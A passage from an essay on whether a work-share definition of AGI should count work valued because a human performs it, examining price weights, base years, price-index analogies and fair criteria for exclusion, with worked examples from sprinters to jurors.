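| 1,000-fold | 62% | 95% | 38% |

The AI is equally capable in every row. At current weights, it stops outperforming humans at "most" work once the relative price has risen 361-fold. At 30% a year, that rise would take about 22 years.

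AI could indeed supply 38% of what people now pay for. But that figure is a bad measure of progress in AI, because coverage has fallen by more than half even though no machine has become less able.

A definition could avoid this by treating the threshold as permanently met once an AI has met it. But then timing would matter too much. An AI that met the threshold early would count as AGI forever, while a better one that arrived after human work had exceeded half of spending could never qualify.

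Price changes can also raise an AI's coverage. With an elasticity of 1.2, the same 1,000-fold price rise would shrink human-provenance work from 5% of spending to 1.3%. An AI that started at 49% coverage would then reach 51% without any new abilities, as long as the other kinds of work kept their relative values. If Trammell is right that human-provenance work will stay a small part of the economy, shifts like this are more likely than a fall to 38%, and they will usually be too small to matter.

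### What if the total includes only work that people still do?

Many estimates of the value of work use wages, which only people earn. *GDPval*, for example, used total pay to choose its occupations. Using wages is reasonable while people do nearly all the work, but a job would disappear from such a total once machines did all of it.

Take the same economy, in which AI outperforms people at work worth 95 out of 100, and hold all the values fixed. These are the results as people leave the automated work:

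| Automated work that people still do | Human-provenance work | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | 5 | 95% |
| 45 | 5 | 90% |
| 5 | 5 | 50% |
| 0 | 5 | 0% |

If a definition scores AI by the share of current wages paid for work it can do, the score falls toward zero as AI takes over, because the only wages left are for work that AI can't supply. Such a definition therefore has to fix wages at an early date or include the value of what machines produce.

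### Togelius's objection

The computer scientist Togelius (2024), in *On the "economic definition" of AGI*, thinks this kind of problem ruins the whole approach. When machines outperform people at some work, it "will simply cease to be so economically valuable", and people will find other things to do. A thousand years ago, hardly anyone could have imagined that few people would farm and many would be financial controllers, rheumatologists or software developers. Togelius finds it preposterous to claim that a technology would be better than people at work they invented in response to it.

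The history of farming supports the claim that automated work loses much of its value. It also shows why current values can mislead. Farming is a small part of today's economy partly because tractors were so useful, but someone in 1900 who learned how small it would become might conclude that tractors would never be very useful.

It is less clear that people will keep finding work that AI is worse at. Farm workers could move into office jobs because tractors couldn't do office work. But an AI that learned new jobs as quickly as people do might outperform them at a new occupation within weeks of the occupation appearing. Togelius's argument is strongest for human-provenance work, where learning faster doesn't help a machine. If most new jobs were of that kind, people could keep finding work however capable AI became.

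In *What will be left for us to work on?*, the computer scientist Narayanan (2026) similarly expects future jobs to be radically different, and argues that no milestone in a company's lab will suddenly put everyone out of work. If that's right, an announcement of AGI would be a poor warning of unemployment, whether or not the definition counted singers' work.

### Fixing the weights in advance

Using base-year weights resolves the part of Togelius's objection about falling value. If farm work was worth 40% of the total in the base year, a machine that outperforms farm workers gets credit for 40%, however cheap food becomes later.

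Tom Davidson used weights of this kind in a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy on how quickly AI might go from doing some cognitive tasks to doing all of them. He defined the starting point as AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, "weighted by 2020 economic value". "Readily" means that organizations could profitably make the necessary changes within a year if they made it a priority. Davidson expected automated tasks to receive a smaller share of GDP afterward because of Baumol's cost disease, but with 2020 weights, that wouldn't lower AI's score.

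The choice of year is arbitrary, though. Davidson's summary of the same work, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, uses 2022 values instead. Two years probably make little difference, but a much older base year could change the answer completely. Togelius imagines taking a language model back to the distant past, where it couldn't sow fields or milk cows. With weights from the year 1000, a good robot farmhand might qualify as AGI, while an AI that outperformed every lawyer and programmer alive would have coverage close to zero.

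Fixed weights also miss new occupations. Davidson acknowledges that new tasks appear in the economy over time. Weights from 1940, for example, would leave out most of today's jobs. This could be a particular problem for human-provenance work if people respond to automation by inventing new kinds of it. An AI could have 95% coverage of the work of 2025 while most people in 2060 earned their living from services that no one had thought of in 2025.

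Updating the weights would help. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which estimates how much economic value AI produces per unit of energy, weights occupations by GDP and employment and recommends recalculating the results as work changes. But each update adds new prices as well as new occupations. With frequent enough updates, base-year weights become current weights, and coverage can fall to 38% again.

For a claim made in 2026, weights from 2025 would be fine, because they cover nearly every existing job and automation hadn't transformed prices by then. In later years, the same weights would reflect the work people do less and less accurately.

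### How price indexes handle the same choice

Government statisticians have the same difficulty when they measure inflation or economic growth. The economist Erwin Diewert discusses two forms of it in *The Early History of Price Index Research* (1993). Substitution bias arises because a fixed basket of goods doesn't reflect people switching to whatever has become cheaper. The basket also leaves out products that didn't exist when statisticians chose it, which causes new good bias.

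The choice of base year can greatly change measured growth. According to Whelan (2000), in *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data*, the US economy grew by 4.5% in 1998 at 1995 prices, 18.8% at 1980 prices and 37.4% at 1970 prices. Computers had become far cheaper and more plentiful, but the calculations using older prices still valued each one at its earlier, much higher price. Whelan questions why any particular base year should be preferred.

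*Using Chain-Weighted NIPA Data* (Jones, 2002) gives an example that closely fits human-provenance work. An economy makes only computers and oranges, and people always spend half their income on each. The number of computers grows by 10% a year while the number of oranges stays the same. Measured at fixed prices, oranges eventually make up almost none of the output, although people still spend half their income on them.

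Human work could nearly vanish from the total in the same way if a definition fixed prices but not quantities. In the 1,000-fold example, people end up buying about 32 times less human work relative to everything else. At base-year prices, human work would then be only 0.2% of the total, and coverage would be 99.8%. To get 95%, a definition has to fix both the price of each kind of work and the quantity people buy.

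The United States stopped using fixed prices for its main growth figures in 1996. It now uses chaining, which measures growth from each year to the next using both years' prices, then links the results. In Jones's example, chaining gives steady growth of 5% a year.

Chained amounts can measure growth but not coverage, because coverage is a share of a total and chained amounts don't add up to their total. Jones divides chained US investment in equipment and software by chained GDP and gets about 3% for 1950 and nearly 12% for 2000, while the true share of spending rose from about 6% to 10%. If computing power kept getting cheaper, the chained ratio could eventually pass 100%, which is impossible for a share.

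New products are hard to handle even with chaining. Reinsdorf and Moulton explain that compact disc players entered the US consumer price index through an existing category for audio equipment, and that this method may miss some of the progress that new varieties bring. Statisticians could similarly put a new occupation into the nearest old one, but a new kind of human companion might have little in common with a home health aide.

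Another solution is to average the results from the base-year and current baskets. The two baskets are equally representative, as the IMF notes, so statisticians often use the Fisher index, which multiplies the two results and takes the square root. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Price index theory* calls combining the two periods a sensible compromise when there's no firm reason to prefer either.

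This method gives 60% when applied to 95% and 38%, but people are unlikely to have a use for that figure. Both baskets in a price index are used to estimate the same thing, the change in prices between two dates, whereas the two coverage figures measure different things: how much of the base year's work AI can do, and how much of today's spending it could serve.

### Would it help to report two figures?

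Instead of choosing whether to count human-provenance work, researchers could publish coverage both with it and without it. If AI gets no credit for such work, the two figures have a simple relationship:

$$\text{coverage with} = \text{coverage without} \times (1-h)$$

Readers could therefore work out *h*, the share of human-provenance work, from the two figures. If coverage is 38% when such work is counted and 100% when it is excluded, *h* is 62%. Readers could also see whether the dispute affected the result. If both figures were above 50%, the AI would qualify either way.

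Researchers already do something similar for other disputed choices. *The Delegation Divide* (2026) estimates how much of each occupation's work people could delegate to AI agents. Its main index counts tasks that agents could do at least partly. One variant counts only tasks they could do completely, and another estimates the share of working time agents could take over.

Publishing figures with and without human-provenance work wouldn't solve the problem of changing prices, however. Suppose that in the base year AI outperforms people at work worth 80, human-provenance work is worth 5, and the other 15 is work that machines can't yet do well. If the last two both become 100 times more expensive relative to the rest, again with an elasticity of 0.5, spending on each rises 10-fold relative to the automated work:

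| | Base-year weights | Current weights |
|---|---|---|
| With human-provenance work | 80% | 29% |
| Without human-provenance work | 84% | 35% |

Leaving out human-provenance work raises coverage by 4 to 6 points here, while changing the date of the weights shifts it by about 50 points. Any task that machines still can't do well may become relatively expensive, so a definition that excluded all work by priests and singers would still need to specify a date for the weights.

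Someone would also have to decide which work to leave out of the second figure, and today that depends mostly on large caring occupations such as home health aides. Two figures also can't settle a case where one is 48% and the other is 52%. A contract or law that takes effect when AGI arrives needs one answer. A company that wanted to announce AGI would have a reason to quote the higher number.

*The Delegation Divide* registered its main index and both variants in advance, which limited the freedom to choose among them later. A definition of AGI could do the same by stating the base year and which figure decides the threshold before anyone knows the result, and the other figure could be published beside it. Readers asking about jobs would still need current weights, because people earn their living at today's prices.

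## Is leaving it out principled or question-begging?

Anyone who leaves work valued because a human performs it out of a definition of AGI needs a reason that would still hold if AI turned out to be good at different things. There is such a reason, but it justifies excluding less work than people may want to exclude, and only people who think the definition should measure what machines can do will accept it.

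The argument goes like this:

1. A definition of AGI should measure what machines are capable of.
2. Being human is not a capability.
3. If a machine falls short at some work only because it isn't human, the shortfall is no evidence about what it is capable of.
4. So a definition of AGI should ignore that shortfall.

Turing relied on much the same idea when he said machines shouldn't be penalised for doing badly in beauty competitions, as did AI Impacts when it told survey respondents to ignore any advantage that comes from being human.

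### Should a definition measure capability?

Supporters of an economic definition reject this premise. They want to know what AI will do to jobs and incomes, and for that purpose it doesn't matter whether a machine loses a customer because its work was bad or because the customer wanted a human.

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, has proposed a test that shows the difference. An AI passes if it can turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. Suppose an AI makes every business decision as well as the best human founder, but ends up with only $600,000 because many customers leave when they learn that no human runs the company. Someone interested in economic effects would say that it failed, but someone interested in capability would want to know how much it would have made if the customers hadn't found out.

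OpenAI's Charter can be read either way, because "outperform" suggests ability, while "economically valuable" depends on what people will pay for. The argument for leaving out work valued because a human performs it still applies if pay only determines how much each kind of work counts, but not if outperforming people requires buyers to prefer what the AI supplies.

No neutral fact settles which purpose is right. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart argue in *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) that every definition of AGI depends on assumptions about what is valuable, and that researchers often treat these as technical matters. For example, the Charter's focus on paid work implies that other work is less valuable. DeepMind's levels leave out physical tasks without explaining why, though such tasks seem no harder to test than others.

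Blili-Hamelin and colleagues don't consider such assumptions a flaw, but they want people to state them openly and give the public a say in them. On their view, leaving out human-provenance work and counting it at whatever price buyers pay are both value choices. That doesn't make either one circular, because a choice is circular only if it depends on the result it is supposed to help decide.

### Is being human a capability?

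Being human is more like being ordained or being a citizen than like running, listening or sewing, because nobody becomes more human with practice. A Catholic layman with a doctorate in theology can't absolve anyone, and ordination wouldn't make him any wiser. A French tourist can't serve on an American jury, however well they would follow the evidence.

So the premise seems right, but being human comes with many other things, such as feelings, a childhood, a body that can be hurt, and legal responsibility. A buyer who asks for a human may really want one of these, and some of them may be capabilities.

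### When is not being human the only problem?

The argument is hard to apply in practice mainly because of the word "only", since people often have mixed reasons for wanting a human. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026) reports what German-speaking survey respondents wrote about using AI for legal problems. One said that AI wouldn't always guarantee human judgment in each case. Another thought that it couldn't fully grasp the emotional and social sides of a conflict, and a third wanted a human to check its work first.

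Most of these are doubts about quality, which a good enough machine could remove. But one respondent wrote that human communication "will always beat" AI, which could be a prediction about quality or a refusal to accept a machine no matter how good it gets. All four respondents might have said yes to a survey that asked only whether they wanted a human involved.

Even when not being human is the machine's only problem, to "ignore" the shortfall could mean either dropping the work from the total or counting it as a success. In the invented economy from earlier, all work is worth 100, human-provenance work is worth 8, and AI outperforms humans at other work worth 48. Dropping the 8 gives coverage of 48/92, or 52%, while counting it as a success gives 56/100, or 56%. The argument supports only the lower figure, because a shortfall that is no evidence about capability can't be evidence that the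 machine is capable.

### How leaving work out can beg the question

An argument begs the question if it assumes what it is supposed to show. Suppose again that all work is worth 100, that AI outperforms humans at work worth $A$, and that someone leaves out other work worth $H$. Then

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{A}{100-H}$$

If people call work "human-provenance" just because AI fails at it, $H$ equals $100-A$, and coverage is always 100%. A pocket calculator that outperformed people only at arithmetic, worth 1 out of the total 100, would then qualify as AGI.

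Nobody is likely to cheat this openly. But the category could grow a little whenever AI disappointed. The table shows an AI that outperforms humans at work worth 40 and fails at the other 60:

| Failures relabeled as human-provenance work | Denominator | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 40% |
| 6 | 94 | 43% |
| 15 | 85 | 47% |
| 20 | 80 | 50% |
| 30 | 70 | 57% |
| 60 | 40 | 100% |

Relabeling slightly more than a third of its failures is enough to take this AI past the halfway mark.

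Teaching, nursing and therapy are the most likely places for this to happen, because they are large fields in which people do value human contact. Suppose pupils with an AI tutor fall behind in math. A company that wants to announce AGI could say that children need a human teacher and drop teaching from the total, which would raise the share of work its AI covers. If a later version taught better than people do, the company could put teaching back, take credit for it, and raise the share again.

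Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe a similar real case. In 2023 the AI researchers Agüera y Arcas and Norvig wrote that language models had already achieved the "most important parts" of AGI. Those models were still bad at arithmetic and at sticking to facts, and the researchers didn't explain why these skills mattered less than translation or coding, which the models did well. An older parallel comes from intelligence testing, where Boring complained in 1923 that intelligence "is what the tests test", because researchers had set aside most of what people mean by the word in favor of what they could measure.

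The category can also widen unintentionally. *A taxonomy of jobs deeply resistant to TAI automation*, a forum post about work that might survive "transformative AI", groups nannies, primary school teachers, religious leaders and hospice caregivers together. It gives several reasons these jobs would last: robots would cost too much, they would be bad at eye contact and at conveying empathy, and customers would feel distrust and alienation simply from knowing they were dealing with an AI.

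Only the last reason, distrust, concerns provenance, and even that may be partly a worry about quality. This mix of reasons doesn't matter much in a forecast of which jobs will last. But if a definition of AGI left out the same group of jobs, a system could meet it despite being expensive and bad at eye contact. Leaving out Imas's relational sector would cause the same problem, since it includes jobs in which the human aspect is only part of the value.

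Intuition is a poor guide to which jobs people value because a human does them. The economist Daniel Susskind points out in *What will remain for people to do* that professionals often say their work depends on personal contact, but that people have accepted automated checkouts, tax software and robo-advisers. Many customers used to deal with friendly cashiers and accountants but turned out to want only their groceries or their tax return.

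### How wording can make success impossible

The opposite mistake is to define a task so that no machine could ever do it. Until the middle of the 20th century, a "computer" was usually a person who did calculations for a living. Customers only wanted the right numbers, but if an economist in 1940 had defined the work as "calculation by a human", no electronic machine could ever have done any of it.

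Any job can be described so that only a human can do it. A taxi trip becomes "a ride with a human driver" and a tax return becomes "a return prepared by a human". If a definition of AGI described every task this way, coverage would stay at zero however good AI became. It would be just as circular to relabel every task AI fails as human-only and leave it out, since coverage would then always be 100%.

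Trammell claims in the Forethought essay that human performers are part of what makes a concert. That claim has a better basis, because many people in the audience do want to see humans play. But the meaning of "concert" can't establish that preference. The evidence would have to come from how audiences treated an equally good robot orchestra.

We can avoid both mistakes by describing the result without mentioning who produced it, then using the provenance test to find out whether buyers care who did.

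### What if machines lack something real?

The hardest objection to leaving this work out is that buyers who want a human may be paying for a real difference in the service. A dying patient, for example, may want to talk to someone who will also die one day. If machines can't offer that, it isn't obvious why a definition of AGI should leave the work out.

The philosopher Denis Dutton defended such buyers long before generative AI. In *Artistic Crimes* (1979), he imagines a man called Smith who is thrilled by a recording of some very difficult Liszt piano pieces. Then a friend tells him that the pianist played them at practice speed and engineers sped up the recording. Smith loses his enthusiasm, even though the recording sounds the same as before.

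The writer Arthur Koestler thought that a work's origin had nothing to do with its beauty, which would make Smith confused or a snob. Dutton thinks Smith is reasonable, because when we listen to a pianist we admire what someone has managed to do with ten fingers, and the recording gave a false impression of that. He thinks forgeries are wrong for the same reason, that they misrepresent an achievement. On this view, a work of art that turns out to have a radically different origin is "no longer the same object".

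If this is right, a work of art can't stay the same when its maker changes. But that doesn't show that a machine is less able. Dutton quotes the philosopher Kendall Walton, who remarked that if God is as powerful as people suppose, making the Grand Canyon was too easy to be much of an achievement. Similarly, the more easily a robot pianist plays Liszt, the less there is to admire in the way we admire a person. Because this shortfall grows as the machine gets better, it can't be a measure of missing ability.

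Dutton's argument also isn't mainly about humans and machines, since his chief example is Han van Meegeren, a human painter whose fake Vermeers fooled experts in the 1930s. Dutton accepts that ideas of achievement change. Listeners might come to admire the engineers' skill at changing the speed of a recording, provided they knew about it. Susskind similarly suggests that people may one day value some music because an AI made it, astonished that a machine could draw on the whole of human experience. A premium for human work may therefore not last.

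### Can a preference be reasonable and still say nothing about skill?

The law professor Douglas Kysar makes a broader case for caring how things are made. In *Preferences for Processes* (2004), he argues that shoppers have at least three sensible reasons to care. They may want to change how producers behave, express a view, or live by their own moral standards. Regulators and trade lawyers often treat a product's history as irrelevant unless it changes the product itself, a distinction Kysar calls "too thin and formalistic" for these reasons.

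People who keep kosher are an example of the last. They generally aren't trying to change the food industry. Some kosher rules limit who may handle the food. This doesn't affect its taste or nutrition, but it makes the food worth more to people who follow the rules.

All three reasons could apply to human work. A customer might buy a bowl from a human potter to keep potters in business, to show support for crafts, or because they think it is the right way to live. This helps supporters of an economic definition, since it makes the provenance premium as genuine a part of demand as any other.

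The kosher example doesn't support treating the premium for human work as a measure of skill. Kosher rules may exclude a butcher who is just as good with a knife, and customers who buy elsewhere needn't think that butcher is less skilled.

Some preferences about who does the work are much less respectable. Kysar notes that in the 1960s white supremacists boycotted white-owned shops whose owners they regarded as race traitors. The lost sales were poor evidence of how well the owners could run a shop, just as sales are poor evidence of a machine's ability when buyers prefer a human. The cases are alike only in that respect, and the comparison doesn't imply that preferring a human to a machine is a form of prejudice. Kysar separates discrimination against people from objections to a choice that a manufacturer has made and could reverse, and using a machine is a choice of that kind.

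### Shared experience, accountability and mortality

Shared experience is a harder case for the argument. In *What will remain for people to do*, Susskind says that machines often outperform people at recognizing what someone feels but have made no progress on feeling it too, and he expects none unless AI becomes conscious in some sense.

Suppose a widow wants a counselor who can feel some of her grief. If she would be happy to talk to an alien who feels grief, she wants someone with feelings, whether or not they are human. The argument for leaving work out applies only when a machine's one problem is that it isn't human, so it would not then cover this counseling.

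Whether the machine's lack of feeling should count against it depends on the definition. DeepMind's levels are based on what AI achieves rather than how, so they leave out consciousness and sentience, as Blili-Hamelin and colleagues note. Under such a definition, a machine that comforted the widow just as well without feeling anything would lose no credit. Another definition could require feeling. Whoever writes the definition has to state its rule before anyone knows how well machines will do. It would also be a mistake to assume that machines without feelings must be worse at comforting people, because that has to be tested by experiment.

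Accountability is partly a legal matter and partly an ability. A court can jail a negligent doctor but not a machine, because of how law and punishment work rather than any difference in medical skill. Explaining a decision honestly, however, is an ability. *Judge AI* (2026) argues that a democracy would probably not accept AI judges whose written reasons weren't how they actually reached their decisions, but it also suggests that human judges' written reasons have the same flaw. If the public tolerates this in people and would reject it in a machine that behaved identically, part of the objection is a preference for humans.

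The same imaginary visitor helps to sort these cases:

| What the buyer wants | Would a suitable non-human visitor do? | Is it an ability? | Treatment in a definition based on capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement within human limits | No | No | Leave out |
| Someone who will also die | Probably | No | Leave out |
| Someone a court can punish | Yes, if the law applies to visitors | No | Leave out |
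| Honest reasons for a decision | Yes | Yes | Count |
| Someone who shares a feeling | Yes | Disputed | State the rule in advance |

Mortality is the clearest of these. A machine built to stop working after 80 years might be better company for a dying patient, but it wouldn't be more capable.

### What would make an exclusion fair?

Each of the faults above suggests a condition that a fair exclusion should meet:

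- The criterion must not depend on how well AI does the work.
- Whoever writes the definition must fix the criterion before seeing the results.
- It must apply to aspects of jobs, not to whole jobs.
- The provenance test must show that buyers care about having a human, even when they are convinced that the result is the same.

The first condition is easy to check by looking for work on the list that machines already do very well. Chess is an example, because engines beat every human player and people still pay to watch humans play. If the list contained only work that AI did badly, leaving that work out of the definition would probably be an excuse for AI's shortcomings.

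A criterion fixed in advance may still need revising as tastes change and new jobs appear. But the review dates should also be fixed in advance. Otherwise a company could call for a review whenever its latest model disappointed.

The last two conditions limit how much anyone can gain by stretching the category. Registered nurses earn 3.2% of all US wages. If AI were bad at nursing, someone could drop the whole occupation and remove that 3.2% from the total. But if an experiment showed that patients would pay 5% extra for a human nurse of equal skill, a fair exclusion would remove only 0.16%. To be credited with the rest, AI would still have to do the nursing work well, including giving the right doses.

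Where nobody has run such an experiment, the best default is probably to exclude no work from the definition and judge the AI on its results. This slightly overrates an AI that already does the job well, because it gets credit for a premium it couldn't earn. But it doesn't help an AI that does the job badly, and that is when people have the most reason to stretch the category of work valued because a human performs it.

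For a sprint title or a sacrament, the rules or doctrine can show that a human must do the work, without an experiment. Relying on them doesn't beg the question, because they weren't written to make AI look better. The Catholic rules on absolution are an example.

### Six workers

These are the results of applying the four conditions to six kinds of work:

| Worker | Dropped | Still counted |
|---|---|---|
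| Sprinter | Titles, records and prizes reserved for humans | Covering 100 meters quickly |
| Priest hearing confession | Absolution | Listening, understanding and giving advice |
| Nursery worker | Nothing yet | Keeping children safe, comforting them, teaching them and noticing illness |
| Therapist | Nothing yet, but later perhaps a premium for a human listener | Choosing a treatment, noticing danger and helping the client recover |
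| Bespoke tailor | The premium for handmade work | Fit, cut, finish and advice on style |
| Juror | Being a fellow citizen, if the public values that in itself | Following evidence, judging witnesses, arguing and reaching a sound verdict |

The sprinter is the easiest case. Robots already run faster, so nobody could be excluding human titles from a definition of AGI to hide a weakness in machines. Almost all of a sprinter's income depends on those titles, so excluding them also leaves machines with very little credit for being faster.

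The priest's case is more complicated because parishes don't price absolution separately. Absolution is most of the value of confession to many Catholics, who would stay home without it. Dividing the priest's pay by time would understate that value, since the words may take less than a minute of a ten-minute confession and so account for less than a tenth of the pay. Only the value of the advice by itself stays in the total, and it can be roughly estimated from the fee of a counselor with similar skills.

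Buyers can put a price on having a human tailor do the work. Suppose a customer pays $3,000 for the work on a handmade suit, but would pay only $2,400 if a machine had made an identical one. A definition of AGI that leaves out the value of human performance would exclude the $600 difference and still count the other $2,400. A machine whose jackets pulled at the shoulders would get no credit for the $2,400. Calling all tailoring a human craft would exclude the full $3,000, including the work that the machine does badly.

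Therapy is a difficult case because a client's beliefs about the therapist may affect the result. Suppose a machine helps 60% of clients recover when they think it is human and 50% when they know it isn't, while human therapists help 55%. The machine has the skill to outperform the humans, but clients' knowledge that it is a machine lowers its recovery rate by 10 points. A definition based on capability would use the 60% figure, and an economic one would use the 50%, since people would normally know what they were paying for. Measuring the 60% would be hard to justify because it would mean deceiving people who need treatment. Studies that put false labels on written replies are easier to run, but they don't measure whether anyone recovers.

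Nursery work currently has the weakest case for exclusion, even though the public strongly objects to automating childcare. Many of the reasons parents might give are about results. They may fear that a child raised partly by robots would learn to talk later or have trouble trusting people. If that happened, the robots would be worse at childcare and should lose credit for it. Parents would show a preference for humans as such only if they still refused robots after seeing good evidence that robots don't cause these problems. No experiment has yet measured what parents would pay for a human carer given such evidence, so all of a nursery worker's pay stays in the total.

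The law alone doesn't justify excluding jurors' work, because laws can change. As with judges, the exclusion needs evidence that the public values having a human for its own sake, which it may well do. Susskind quotes the philosopher John Tasioulas, who sees a kind of "solidarity" in one human judging another, and a better machine couldn't supply that. But courts pay jurors so little that excluding their work would barely affect a definition based on "most" valuable work.
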